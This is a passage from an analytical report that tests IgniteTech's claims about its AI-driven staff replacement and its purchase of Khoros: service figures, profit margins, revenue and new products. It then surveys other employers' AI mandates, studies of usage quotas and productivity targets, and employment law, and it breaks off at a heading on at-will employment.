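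In a review in Gartner's *Khoros Communities*, a director of community at an IT services firm described the same problem in August 2025 and gave the product two stars out of five. The reviewer said that the firm had been through four account managers in a short time, that the newest was "completely unfamiliar with our product or use case" because of the purchase, and that staff closed bug reports without fixing them. An IT support associate gave the product five stars in February 2026 and praised its moderation and analytics, without mentioning the new owner.

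Unhappy customers are more likely to post, so we can't infer from these complaints how many of the 2,000 customers felt the same way. They are still good evidence of what went wrong, because people with no apparent connection to each other described the same loss of knowledge in the same summer. Gartner's average of 3.9 is much less useful because it comes from only 16 ratings, some of them years older than the purchase.

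### The service figures

In its April 2026 announcement of a community product called Aurora AI, Khoros (2026) reported that since the purchase IgniteTech's operations had "achieved ticket resolution rates from 5% to 60%", cut support backlogs by 82% and cut platform downtime by 97%. Khoros repeated the sentence word for word the next day when it announced a second product, Iris AI. It did not explain in either release how it measured these figures.

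Khoros' About page, which another website has copied, defines two of the figures differently. In Khoros' *A Platform for Digital-First Customer Engagement*, the 60% is how much faster support resolves tickets, and the 82% is the share of the engineering backlog the company has cleared. If 100 customers report a problem, a 60% resolution rate means 60 of them get it solved. A 60% faster resolution means an answer that used to take ten hours now takes four. Somebody at the company seems to have confused the two measures.

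"5% to 60%" probably refers to the share of tickets that software closes without a person, since Kayako reported about 50% for that in its first week. It is unlikely to measure overall service, because a support desk that left 95% of its tickets unresolved would have kept almost no customers.

The percentage reduction in the backlog depends on the starting point. Kayako reported that its backlog fell 19% in eight weeks, from 1,363 tickets to 1,105, which was still 68% above the 657 tickets it had a few weeks before the switch. Khoros may have reached an 82% reduction later. But if it counted from the peak of 1,363, about 245 tickets would remain, only 63% below the 657. Part of the reduction would then have come from clearing a backlog that grew around the time the company changed hands.

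The 97% is the hardest figure to believe. Pingoru's *Khoros Outage History*, which collects incidents from Khoros' status page, counts 73 since 26 September 2025, totalling 1,602 hours. That total greatly overstates the downtime because many incidents affected only analytics or a single social network, and Khoros keeps an incident open while it checks the repair. On 1 July 2026, for example, it fixed an Asia-Pacific login fault within an hour but did not close the incident for almost two days.

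Some failures were serious, however. On 2 April 2026, eight days before the first of the two releases, some customers' community sites in the United States and Europe stopped working, and Pingoru lists the incident as lasting 26 hours. If Khoros counted that outage in full, a 97% cut would mean there were about 870 hours (36 days) of downtime in the earlier period. The company may have left the outage out because it came too late, or given it less weight because only some sites were down. Pingoru has no figures from before the purchase, so its records can't show whether reliability improved.

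In the one-year message, Khoros management promised better uptime and "faster, sharper incident response". They seemed to be acknowledging that customers were still having trouble.

### The new products and how far they had got

The company's best evidence that its new team could build things quickly is a tool for reading and posting on X, formerly Twitter. Wilson (2026), in *After Its IgniteTech Acquisition, Khoros Unveils Aurora AI and Iris AI*, reported for the trade site CX Today that X had cut off two Khoros products from its data. IgniteTech's AI team built the tool as a replacement and gave it to customers free of charge in under ten days. Khoros then decided to rebuild its products instead of patching them.

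Wilson's account is favourable and relies heavily on the company. It presents a quotation from Chris Tranquill, the former chief executive of Khoros, as confirmation of the company's direction, but the quotation comes from the May 2025 announcement of the purchase, before the new owner had done anything. No customer who used the X tool appears in the article.

Aurora AI is meant to answer the roughly 30% of questions in online communities that go unanswered. Its first three AI tools draft answers, moderate posts and automate routine tasks, and all three were still in beta at the launch in April. Iris AI combines social media publishing with customer service. Vaughan said in Khoros (2026) that AI had let the company rewrite more than 15 years of old code in less than a year.

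Some customers waited about six months for features the company had announced. The April release listed LinkedIn, YouTube and TikTok among the networks that Iris AI supported. But according to Khoros, customer-service teams only began moving to Iris AI on 21 October, and at first they could use it to reply only on Facebook and Instagram, and on X if they had their own access key. Replies on LinkedIn, YouTube and TikTok followed on 4 November. Adding these within two weeks was fast, which supports what Vaughan says about the new team's speed.

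Aurora AI was moving slowly into daily use too. By the autumn of 2026, customers could try its three AI tools on test copies of their communities, and Khoros would switch them on for real users only when a customer asked. Caution is sensible for software that posts answers in a company's name. One feature seems to be about a year late. IgniteTech had promised to deliver, by the end of 2025, a tool for correcting AI systems' answers about a brand, but the 2026 plan scheduled something very similar for the fourth quarter.

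Despite earlier fears, the new owner had not let the product decay. Khoros published large updates to its community software throughout 2026, and another update to Iris AI began on 17 November. Khoros still supported Classic, its older community product, and had announced no end date for it, but would not add new features. Khoros was offering to move customers to Aurora AI free until the end of the year. It said such moves had cost up to $500,000 under the previous owner.

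### Whether customers left

Competitors saw an opportunity in the layoffs. In July 2025, seven weeks after the purchase, Discourse, a rival maker of community software, held an online seminar on how to switch. In *Webinar*, Discourse's product director called Khoros' future "a bit uncertain". Discourse profits from that worry, so its account of customers' mood needs independent support.

Orit Yehezkel, who had helped lead a large organisation's move from Khoros to Discourse, said the organisation left because Khoros had limited functions and was hard to use, especially on mobile phones. Yehezkel did not mention layoffs. A migration of that size takes months, so the organisation had almost certainly decided to leave before IgniteTech bought Khoros. The case shows that Khoros already had problems with its product, but it does not show what effect replacing the staff had.

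Khoros management complained in the one-year message about "secondhand talk" from "people who stand to gain from the telling". That fairly describes Discourse and the law firm, but not the paying customers who complained on Khoros' own forum. Management also wrote that large enterprises were switching to Khoros, but named none.

The company has also changed how it describes its size. In May 2025 the figure was the 2,000 companies Khoros served. In the April 2026 releases it was the more than 4,000 communities Khoros had "powered" since 2001, a running total that can't fall when customers leave.

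## What the profits and new products show

Vaughan defends the replacements by pointing to their results. IgniteTech is private and publishes no accounts, so nearly all the figures come from him or from the company's press releases. Fortune reviewed headcount figures, but Lichtenberg cites only Vaughan for the profit margin.

| Claimed result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| EBITDA margin "near 75%" in 2024 | Vaughan, to Lichtenberg |
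| Nine-figure revenue, meaning at least $100 million a year | Vaughan, to Lichtenberg and on AI First with Adam and Andy |
| More revenue per employee than Google, OpenAI or Meta | Vaughan, on the podcast |
| Two new AI products by the end of 2024 | Lichtenberg |
| Three new AI products in the first year | Vaughan, on the podcast |
| Customer-ready products in as little as four days | Vaughan, to Lichtenberg |
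| A working demonstration for customers in five days | Vaughan, on the podcast |
| No engineer types out code any more | Vaughan, on the podcast |

### How old software can earn 75%

EBITDA means earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and the EBITDA margin is those earnings as a share of revenue. A company with revenue of $100 million and a 75% margin spends only $25 million on staff, servers and everything else it needs to operate.

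A 75% profit margin leaves a software company extremely little to spend on running the business. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Enterprise SaaS Public Comp Sheet and Valuation Guide* puts the median gross margin of listed companies that sell business software by subscription at nearly 77% in 2025. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product, such as hosting and support. A typical company with $100 million of revenue therefore has about $77 million left before it pays for development, sales and administration. To keep $75 million as profit, it could spend only about $2 million on all three.

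IgniteTech can do better because much of its software is old. Its products include Computron, an accounting system, and ObjectStore, a database, both among the 12 to which it added AI assistants in April 2024. Customers who have built their work around such a system often keep paying because moving to another is expensive and risky. The owner needs few salespeople and can limit development to repairs.

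Suppose a company with $100 million in revenue employs 200 people to look after products like these at $60,000 a year each, the pay in most of Crossover's adverts for IgniteTech. They would cost $12 million, so the company could spend another $13 million on servers, senior managers and other expenses and still have a 75% margin without using any AI. If it employed 200 Americans instead, at $180,000 each including benefits, they would cost $36 million and the margin could not exceed 64%.

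ESW had a lot of practice at this. Daly counted more than 50 software acquisitions by the time it bought Jive in 2017, typically of "old-line" companies out of step with their markets. IgniteTech also uses ESW's "centralized services", so it needn't maintain every department itself. This saves money but makes the margin harder to interpret. If ESW does $10 million of work for IgniteTech and charges only $5 million, IgniteTech's margin on $100 million of revenue is five points higher than if it had paid the full amount, but the group's profit is the same.

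EBITDA also leaves out the price of buying companies. Accounting rules sometimes let a company spread the cost of developing a product over several years, and EBITDA then excludes that cost too. IgniteTech could therefore have spent a lot on its AI products without lowering the 75% figure, but whether it did is unknown.

The new products can't have added much to the 2024 result. IgniteTech (2024) announced one of the two, MyPersonas for Jive, only that November. Almost all the year's revenue must have come from older software, which AI may have made cheaper to support, though Vaughan has not published the saving. Many business-software contracts run for a year or more, so customers who disliked the upheaval could still have been paying when the year ended.

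### The margin before 2023

No margin from before the AI programme is available to compare with the 2024 figure. The next best guide would be the target margins of IgniteTech's owner, ESW, but ESW is also private and doesn't seem to publish them.

The price of Jive, about 1.7 times annual revenue, isn't enough to infer the target margin, because the purchase could be a good deal at either 75% or 40%. If revenue held steady, the buyer would recover the price in a little over two years at a 75% margin and a little over four at 40%.

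Even if the target were known, it would be a poor substitute for the actual figures. Bain & Company's *Wanted Margin Growth in Software Investing* (2025) found that margin growth five years after software buyouts fell far short of the buyers' plans on average. Bain attributes this to growth and rising prices for software companies, which gave buyers good returns without higher margins. ESW depends much more on cutting costs, so it may come closer to its plans than most buyers.

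The verdict on the programme changes a great deal with the starting point. For a company that had $100 million of revenue beforehand, the arithmetic is:

| | 40% margin before | 70% margin before |
|---|---|---|
| Costs before | $60 million | $30 million |
| Saving needed to reach 75% on the same revenue | $35 million, or 58% of costs | $5 million, or 17% of costs |
| Revenue needed to reach 75% at the same costs | $240 million | $120 million |

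If the margin was already 70%, ESW's ordinary method explains nearly all of the profit, and a few routine savings could explain the rest. Replacing staff would then have done no visible harm to profits, but it would not have produced what Lichtenberg calls "extraordinary results".

A rise from 40% would be much more impressive, but harder to reconcile with Vaughan's statement that the company replaced people instead of cutting jobs. If it kept about the same number of staff, it could hardly have saved $35 million without paying them much less, unless most of the savings came from elsewhere. Lower pay would strengthen the charge that the programme was about cheap labour. If AI let the company manage with far fewer people, the programme was partly a job cut.

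IgniteTech's earlier margin was probably closer to 70%. ESW had owned the company for a decade, and many of its workers were already contractors on ESW's terms.

The comparison would also have to cover the same products, and IgniteTech added Jive only in 2023. If IgniteTech had $60 million of revenue at a 70% margin and took over a product with $40 million of revenue at an 82.5% margin, its overall margin would rise to 75% without any product becoming more profitable.

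### How large the company is

Wilkins called IgniteTech a "$26 million software firm" without giving a source. Vaughan gave a nine-figure total on AI First with Adam and Andy, but it includes GFI, so IgniteTech alone could be below $100 million. This may explain part of the gap between the two numbers.

IgniteTech's own revenue, without GFI, is probably well above $26 million. Otherwise GFI would have to bring in at least $74 million, almost three times as much as the company Vaughan calls "our mothership". Jive's history also suggests this. ESW paid $462 million for Jive, and even if half of that paid for Jive's cash, the price implies annual revenue of about $136 million in 2017. Jive has shrunk since, but for IgniteTech's revenue to be only $26 million, Jive would have to have lost more than four fifths of its revenue, even if IgniteTech's other products brought in nothing.

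The smaller figure may come from one of the databases that estimate the size of private companies. Their figures vary widely. ATDb's *IgniteTech*, an automated profile, gives revenue of $200 million to $500 million and a staff of 1,001 to 5,000, while ZoomInfo's *Ignite Tech* gives a staff of 51 to 200.

Outsiders can't check Vaughan's claim that revenue per employee "leads almost every enterprise software company in the world". He named Google, OpenAI and Meta among those it beats. Google's parent Alphabet and Meta each took in about $2 million per employee in 2024, according to their published accounts. If Vaughan's "hundreds" of staff cover all three of his companies, his ranges allow anything from about $200,000 to $10 million per employee. With 300 people, the companies would need $600 million of revenue to match Alphabet.

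The ratio also depends on whom he counts, and would look much better if he left out contractors or the people at ESW who provide the central services. And old products with few developers tend to earn a lot per employee whether or not anybody uses AI.

IgniteTech's 2024 profit margin, which Lichtenberg put near 75%, doesn't include Khoros. Lichtenberg wrote that IgniteTech achieved it "all while completing a major acquisition, Khoros", but IgniteTech bought Khoros in May 2025.

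The difference is large, because Vaughan described Khoros as equal in size to IgniteTech, and Khoros's management said it had been losing millions. If a $100 million business with a 75% margin buys another $100 million business that loses $5 million, the combined margin is 35%. Khoros's results would be a better test of Vaughan's methods than the 2024 figure, since Khoros is at least known to have started with a loss. He does not seem to have published a margin for 2025 or for Khoros alone.

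### Two products or three

By the end of 2024, IgniteTech had launched two new products, MyPersonas and Eloquens AI, which automates email. When Vaughan counted the first year's products on the podcast, he said "two, sorry, three". Two seems to have been right, since the company's home page, *The world has changed, and so have we*, still listed two in November 2025, and IgniteTech unveiled the third, a meeting scheduler called Adminio AI, the following February (IgniteTech, 2026). By June, Vaughan was claiming in an IgniteTech press release that the company had produced three products in 24 months.

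Vaughan said the company had built no products from scratch in a year before the programme. This mostly reflects IgniteTech's strategy of growing by buying finished products, so it is poor evidence that the old staff couldn't have built new ones if asked.

Some of the staff who were replaced may have helped build the new products. IgniteTech first previewed MyPersonas at a conference in Las Vegas in March 2024, before it had hired most of its new team. Vaughan said the new products were mostly the work of people who had joined within the previous year and a half. Both can be true if a small early group produced the idea and a first version, and later hires finished it.

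The company boasted that MyPersonas took "just eight months from concept to market". That is also the time between the March preview and the November release, so the count may leave out work done before the preview. Vaughan put the old development cycle at five or six quarters, or 15 to 18 months. By these figures, the company had roughly halved its development time, which is a big improvement, but eight months is still far longer than four days.

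The shortest times probably refer to much smaller pieces of work. On the podcast, Vaughan said that a team went from "can we" to a first customer demonstration in five days, with only the basic functions working. This may have been the tool for X that Khoros gave its customers in under ten days. Unlike a demonstration, which only has to work once for someone who knows how to use it, a finished product has to handle unexpected data, access rights and a customer's security checks.

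Fast prototypes are still useful because they let a company drop a bad idea before spending a year on it. Vaughan calls his method "sell, design, build". Staff show customers working software instead of slides about future plans, change it within days based on feedback, and only then write the finished version.

Evidence that customers bought the results is missing. Adam Brotman, one of the hosts, asked whether the new approach helped the company close sales faster or more often. Vaughan replied that it had improved the "quantity and velocity of innovation" that the company could sell. He said customers would pay for working features but not for a plan, and he gave no sales figures.

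IgniteTech's *How To Navigate the AI Wave* (2025), a summary of an interview about Eloquens AI and MyPersonas, mentions customer testimonials but names no customers. The June 2026 release names none either. There seem to be no public independent reviews of the two products. Some large companies don't let suppliers use their names, but after about a year and a half on the market, a successful product would normally have at least one customer willing to be quoted.

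IgniteTech still described all three products as "patent-pending" in June 2026, meaning only that it had applied for patents. Patents often take two years or more to be granted, so the wait doesn't count against the products, but the applications don't show that the products are original or good.

### AI that repairs the software

On 4 November 2026 IgniteTech announced "AI That Fixes, Tests and Ships Around the Clock". The company said the AI takes a bug report, fixes the fault, tests the fix, releases it and tells the customer, and stressed that it was not an assistant for engineers.

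Four weeks later, Vaughan's other company, GFI Software (2026), published the first numbers. It announced that its system, GFI iHarness, had delivered "dozens of fixes in under six weeks" by diagnosing reported problems, then writing and testing the repairs.

This is believable, given what coding agents could do by late 2026. How much it matters depends on how many faults customers reported, since 36 fixes would be 72% of 50 reports but less than 4% of 1,000. It would help to know what share of reports the AI resolves without help, how often its repairs fail or break something else, how long customers used to wait, and whether an engineer approves each repair before customers receive it.

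If the system works well, it weakens the engineers' old objection that AI didn't know the code. But it gives only limited support to Vaughan's emphasis on belief, because a company that had kept its sceptical engineers could also use software that repairs an old product from a bug report. Those engineers might be the best people to check the repairs.

IgniteTech and GFI may now need fewer engineers for maintenance, regardless of what those engineers think of AI. That would be automation, unlike the staff turnover of 2023 and 2024.

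### The missing comparison

Suppose IgniteTech's new team produces twice as much as the old team did in 2022. AI tools have improved enormously since then, and the old team would have had them too. If it would have produced 80% more with them, replacing it accounts for only 20 points of the 100-point gain, before subtracting the cost of hiring and the effect of lost knowledge. If it would have produced just 10% more, Vaughan was right to replace it. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because the old team never got the later tools.

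IgniteTech would probably have made more than a trivial gain by keeping its staff, since Microsoft's engineers got more done with coding agents in 2026 without the company first replacing 80% of them. But that doesn't show how the people who left IgniteTech would have done.

IgniteTech could also have replaced its staff more slowly. If a fifth of the staff left each year for ordinary reasons and the company hired only people keen on AI in their place, about half the workforce would be new after three years without any dismissals. Some of the remaining half would probably have accepted AI as the tools improved. IgniteTech would have had its new team later and might also have launched Eloquens AI and MyPersonas later. That delay could have been expensive, or could have cost almost nothing if few customers were buying them.

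Success stories are also more likely to reach the public, because a chief executive who replaced 80% of the staff and then lost the customers would have little reason to describe it on a podcast. IgniteTech's survival shows that a company with old products and loyal customers can replace most of its staff and stay profitable, at least for a while, but it doesn't show how often other companies would manage it.

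ESW's other companies would make the best comparison, because they have the same owner, similar products and access to the same recruits. If those without an AI programme also had profit margins of about 75% in 2024, IgniteTech's programme probably added little to its profits. If their margins were 55%, Vaughan would have a much stronger case, though product differences could still explain some of the gap.

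IgniteTech could have run a fairer test in early 2024. It had at least a dozen old products, so it could have rebuilt the teams for a randomly chosen half, given the other teams six more months with the newest tools, and then compared the two groups on repair times, new faults and customer renewals.

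## Whether other employers have followed

In June 2026 IBTimes UK wrote that Vaughan's remarks had "sparked fresh debate" about how businesses should adopt AI. But it named no business that had changed anything because of IgniteTech, and said it was uncertain whether other companies would follow. Other employers have pressured staff to use AI, and at least one has dismissed people who didn't, but none appears to have cited IgniteTech as its model.

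### Employers that dismissed people

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, is the clearest case. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports what Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast. Coinbase had bought licences for GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and Armstrong heard that it might take several quarters to get all the engineers started. He gave them until the end of the week to set up the tools, though they didn't have to use them every day yet. He called those who had not done so to a meeting on Saturday and asked them why. Some had just come back from a trip. Others had no good reason, "and they got fired," though Armstrong did not say how many.

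This test was much easier than IgniteTech's. An engineer could probably pass it in a few minutes, whatever they thought of AI, so it is likely that few failed. It tested whether people would follow an instruction, and a sceptic who set up the tools and then ignored them would have kept their job that week.

Fortune (2026) retold the story the following May, when Coinbase cut 14% of its staff. Armstrong wanted fewer layers of management and said AI had greatly sped up the engineers' work. These were job cuts, so they don't add to the number of people dismissed for avoiding AI.

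The consultancy Accenture is a bigger case and harder to classify. The Irish Times' *Accenture to ‘exit’ staff who cannot be retrained for age of AI* (2025) reported that the company's workforce had fallen from 791,000 to 779,000 in three months and that more people would have to go. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said it was removing people for whom "reskilling, based on our experience, is not a viable path". According to HR Leader, retraining was still the company's primary strategy.

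The fall of about 12,000 people was only 1.5% of Accenture's workforce, and the company was also dealing with weak demand for consulting and a squeeze on US government spending. The fall also does not show that 12,000 people failed at AI. Bloomberg reported in *Accenture to Train 700,000 Staffers to Use Agentic AI Technology* (2025) that the company had only begun that month to teach its staff about AI that works on its own, so most of those who had left by then could not have taken the course. Accenture also decided for itself whom it could retrain, so it could have dismissed people who were keen to learn.

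An unnamed company came closer to IgniteTech's method. Wöhle of Mindstone told Lichtenberg that one of his clients had ordered workers to spend every Friday on AI retraining and invited anyone who didn't report back on their work to leave. The client may have copied IgniteTech, or the similarity may be a coincidence. Wöhle did not say when the policy began, how many people left or where the client got the idea.

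Vaughan has at least one public supporter. In Marketing AI Institute's *The Brutal Truth About AI Transformation*, the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, argues that chief executives should offer training and tools, then tell staff that anyone who doesn't use them "will not be part of this company anymore". His rule is milder than what IgniteTech did, because it would remove people who refused or barely tried, but not those who made an effort and still ranked low.

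### Milder pressure, and which came first

Many employers now judge staff partly on their AI use, without having replaced most of their workforce. The newsletter AI Central reported in 2026 that KPMG would grade AI use in that year's performance reviews, that Meta was evaluating employees on their "AI-driven impact", and that Amazon wanted 80% weekly use of its internal coding tools. Microsoft also considers AI use in reviews, according to Money.ca's *This tech CEO once laid off 80% of his staff*. At Shopify, which makes software for online shops, managers must check whether AI could do the work before asking for more staff.

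Some of this pressure came before IgniteTech was well known. Shopify's chief executive had issued his demands to staff by mid-April 2025, four months before Lichtenberg's interview appeared on 17 August. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote about the Coinbase dismissals eight days after the interview, and Armstrong was already speaking of them in the past tense. Vaughan had described his programme earlier to smaller audiences, such as the readers of Ben's Bites, so he may have influenced someone. But executives were more likely reacting to the same new tools at about the same time.

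ITPro's *Punishing workers for refusing to use AI is a terrible idea* called IgniteTech and Coinbase "extreme and exceptions to the norm". That still seems right for dismissals on IgniteTech's scale.

Data from the polling company Gallup might seem to point the other way. Human Resources Director (2026), in *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs*, reports that 62% of laid-off workers had used AI at work once a year or less, compared with 50% of people with jobs. Those figures imply that the odds of having been laid off were about 1.6 times as high for people who hardly used AI as for those who used it more. In technology companies, people who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have lost their jobs as those who used it more often.

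The gap remained when Gallup allowed for age, education, industry and the time since the layoff. But people who don't use AI may do different work from those who do, or work for weaker companies that never bought the tools. Only 1% of those laid off said AI or automation was the main reason, though someone dismissed for avoiding AI might not give that answer. The figures make it plausible that avoiding AI puts a person's job at risk, but they can't show how many employers dismiss people for it.

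By late 2026 some bosses were complaining about their employees' use of AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a chief executive who had banned AI-written internal messages and another who had threatened to fire the next person to send unedited ChatGPT text. It also reports a set of experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted it 68% of the time if the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time if the employee had. An employee who obeys an order to use AI can therefore lose the manager's trust.

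### Employers that retrained or persuaded

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is often cited as a warning because it is said to have replaced customer-service staff with AI and then had to rehire for the same jobs. Klarna disputes this. It told Lichtenberg that it had laid off no employees, because outside firms supply its service agents and it pays them by the amount of work. Its AI assistant reduced that work from the equivalent of about 3,000 full-time agents to 2,300, and later to 2,200. Klarna said the outside firms had moved the first 700 people to other clients, and that its contractor had rehired only two people, for a pilot scheme.

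If these figures are right, Klarna hardly reversed course. The correction is less reassuring for the workers, because it means the outside firms, rather than Klarna, had to find other work for 700 people. The only evidence that they did is Klarna's own statement. In both versions, Klarna automated work and nobody lost a job for refusing to use AI, so it is a poor comparison for IgniteTech.

Ikea, Wöhle's preferred example, told Lichtenberg that it uses AI to automate tasks rather than jobs. This statement of policy included no figures on how many people Ikea had retrained or how well they did.

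*We ran an all-employee AI Month* (Elbeltagi and Burke, 2026), written by two managers at AoFrio, a New Zealand company that makes refrigeration technology, describes four weeks of sessions the company held in August 2026. Everyone already had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude. The month began with demonstrations of both. Staff then spent two weeks building tools for their own jobs, and the month ended with a showcase and prizes. Most of the trainers were colleagues. More than 80% of local employees came to the largest session in person, including some who had said earlier in the year that they would probably skip it because they couldn't see how AI applied to their work. By the fourth week, several of those sceptics were using tools they had built themselves.

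The month produced more than 50 ideas, many of which were in use by the end. One was a tool for investigating connection problems, which had taken engineers up to three hours each. Elbeltagi and Burke help run AoFrio's technology, so they have an interest in describing the month as a success. They give no figures for output or for how many people still used AI afterwards, and attendance at one session is weak evidence of continued use.

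IgniteTech's programme also had prizes and paid-for tools, and Vaughan later added staff demonstrations. AoFrio relied more on colleagues as teachers and had people work on their own problems early. Its later start was also a great advantage, because a beginner in 2026 could build a working tool in an afternoon, whereas IgniteTech's staff began in 2023 with a chatbot that often got things wrong. AoFrio's experience suggests that sceptics can change their minds when the tools are good, but not that the same approach would have saved the jobs of IgniteTech's old workforce.

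### The argument over remedies

Vaughan thinks training can't help a team that doesn't believe in the mission. Widener, the Deloitte vice chair, gave Stoller a different account of the difficulty, saying that companies are asking people to give up methods that have worked for five, ten or 20 years. Widener compared this to telling a cook to let go of everything they know about making spaghetti. On this view, people can believe in AI and still keep falling back on old habits, and the most experienced staff have the most to unlearn.

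Widener also cited a Deloitte study in which executives spent 93% of their AI budgets on technology and 7% on helping staff adopt it. The split doesn't show that 7% is too little, because software can cost more than teaching people to use it, and a company may pay for the hours spent learning out of its ordinary payroll. Deloitte also sells advice on organisational change, so it has an interest in companies spending more on it.

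IgniteTech's experience complicates the argument for spending more on people. In the earlier example of 100 staff on $100,000 each, AI Mondays and the learning allowance cost $600,000. If that were 7% of the AI budget, the company would have had to spend about $8 million on technology, which is most of a year's payroll. It almost certainly spent far less, so the share of its AI budget that went to people was much larger than the average in Deloitte's study, yet it still lost 80% of its staff. Widener could fairly reply that the result depends on what the money buys, and that IgniteTech was slow to teach the basics.

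Other critics object to forcing employees to use AI. Money.ca quotes Martin Colyer, who advises on AI strategy at the HR consultancy LACE Partners, as saying that mandates can "backfire", harming performance and morale and driving people to leave. Laura Gregg of the software company Notion made a similar argument to ITPro, and Ciaran Luttrell of the security company eSentire recommended incentives instead of punishment. All three are giving professional opinions and don't compare companies that used mandates with companies that didn't.

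Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) excerpts a Washington Post report in which Arvind Karunakaran, who researches management at Stanford University, said that mandates may raise productivity for a while, but that employees then tend to feel devalued and find ways to comply only superficially. He said people are much more likely to use AI if employers present it as a chance to learn skills and advance their careers. Vaughan presented it that way, at least at first, when he called the training a gift.

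### What a quota does

The best evidence on whether staff use AI only to meet a requirement comes from a large medical-device company in China. For *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had access to the text and time of every query that about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff sent to the company's AI assistant. In March 2025, when use was voluntary, only 14.8% of them tried it. On 31 March the company ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. It warned people the first time they missed the target and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

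The order got more staff to try the assistant. Another 31.2% used it for the first time in April, and 9.1% in May. The rule applied to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, but a jump that large is unlikely to be a coincidence. Despite the threat of a fine, only about 55% had tried the assistant by the end of May.

Much of the use was worthless. Gong and colleagues classed 31% of queries as repeats or unrelated to work. Of those who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent 220 or fewer. Queries surged towards the end of each month.

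In July head office halved the target to 100, after complaints that 200 took too long. It announced the change so vaguely that 19 branches applied it at once, others waited, and 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year. This let the researchers compare staff under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut the average by 29 queries a month, or 30%. About nine in ten of the lost queries were repeats or off-task, and the number of useful queries hardly changed.

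Sales rose by 7% among the more than 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see. This is surprisingly large, because if a junk query takes two minutes, sending 26 fewer a month saves less than an hour, or about half a per cent of working time. Salespeople may also have asked better questions or come to resent the assistant less. Differences between the branches could explain part of the rise, although their sales had followed similar trends before the change.

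The study compares a high target with a lower one, not with no target, so it doesn't show that mandates fail. It suggests that compulsion helps get people to try a tool, but that a demanding usage target is a bad way to measure what they have learned. IgniteTech took a similar risk when it scored participation in 2023. Its staff stood to lose their jobs rather than 2% of a month's pay, so they had stronger reasons both to learn and to pretend they had.

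### What a productivity target does

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company much more like IgniteTech, one that sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of using AI to double completed code changes per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

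The company nearly reached the goal in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, then grew to about one and a half times the earlier level as they used it more. The extra changes tended to be larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to the best case than to the average.

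The gains built up over months of use, so an employer that judges people after one quarter of training may be judging them too soon. Vaughan thinks a year is too long to wait, but the gains at the company studied took ten months to arrive, though he could say that its developers were at least using the tools. Junior and senior engineers gained about equally, but the gains were concentrated in newer code and barely present in the oldest. Most of IgniteTech's products were old, so even with the tools of 2025 and 2026, an engineer looking after one could have worked willingly with AI and seen little gain.

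With the extra code, each reviewer also handled about twice as many changes as before, automated checks overtook human ones, and human reviewers more often approved code without comment. The company did not have to reverse or repair more changes than before, so quality seems to have held up so far. But people who understand the code still have to check it, and a company that has just replaced most of its engineers has fewer such people.

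### Tools that fit the work, and managers who support them

Staff will often use AI without being ordered to if it appears where they already work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where customer-service agents could use or ignore an AI assistant's suggestions in each chat. Only 17.9% of them never used it. At the medical-device company, where staff had to open a separate chat tool and think of something to ask, 85% did not use it in the first month. The jobs and periods differ, but this rough comparison suggests that much of the apparent resistance to AI is due to inconvenience.

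A Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees in February 2026 supports this. Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, reports how many people used AI at least a few times a week in organisations that provide it:

| Statement | Frequent users among those who strongly agree | Frequent users among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with the systems I use | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% |
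| My organisation supports experimenting | 72% | 44% |
| My organisation has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

These are correlations. An employee who enjoys AI is more likely to notice a manager's encouragement, and managers probably encourage AI use most where it works. Microsoft's records of what engineers did, rather than what they said, show a similar pattern.

Better management could greatly increase frequent AI use, but only up to a point. In Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, only 36% of employees at organisations adopting AI strongly agreed that their manager supported it. Combined with Kemp's figures, this suggests that about 56% of them use AI frequently. If managers caused the whole difference in use between employees with and without that support, which is unlikely, giving everybody a supportive manager would raise the share to 78%, leaving more than a fifth who use AI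 rarely or never.

Kemp also asked people whose employer provides AI but who never use it at work why they don't. Almost half preferred to keep working as they do now, and 39% didn't believe AI could help with their job. A good demonstration by colleagues might win over many of them, as seems to have happened at AoFrio. But 43% said they were ethically opposed to using AI, compared with 25% of those who use it occasionally. Lessons in writing prompts are unlikely to change that, and here Vaughan is probably right that training can't create belief.

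## What the law allows when staff refuse to use AI

In the United States, an employer can usually dismiss staff who refuse to use AI, unless the dismissal breaks a specific law. In Britain, it needs a fair reason and has to follow a fair procedure. Many of the people who left IgniteTech may have had little protection under either country's law, because they were very likely independent contractors and could live almost anywhere.

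### Contractors, employees and borders

Dismissal law mainly protects employees. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes in Britain, says employers must follow a fair procedure when they dismiss someone for conduct or capability, but only if that person is legally an employee. A company can usually end a contractor's work by giving any notice the contract requires, regardless of the contractor's attitude to AI.

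To decide whether someone is an employee or a contractor, courts in many countries look at how the person works, including who controls the hours, and not just at the contract's label. Full-time, long-term work under software that tracks every minute looks like employment, while paying for one's own equipment and taxes looks more like running a business. Two people with identical contracts could have different rights in different countries.

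A remote employee is generally protected by the law of the country where they work, wherever the employer is. In Britain and the European Union, an employment contract can be governed by Texan law, but the employee keeps the basic protection they would have had without that choice. American discrimination law covers US citizens working abroad for American companies, but not their foreign colleagues there. IgniteTech has not said how many people it employed in each country.

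### At-will employment and its limits

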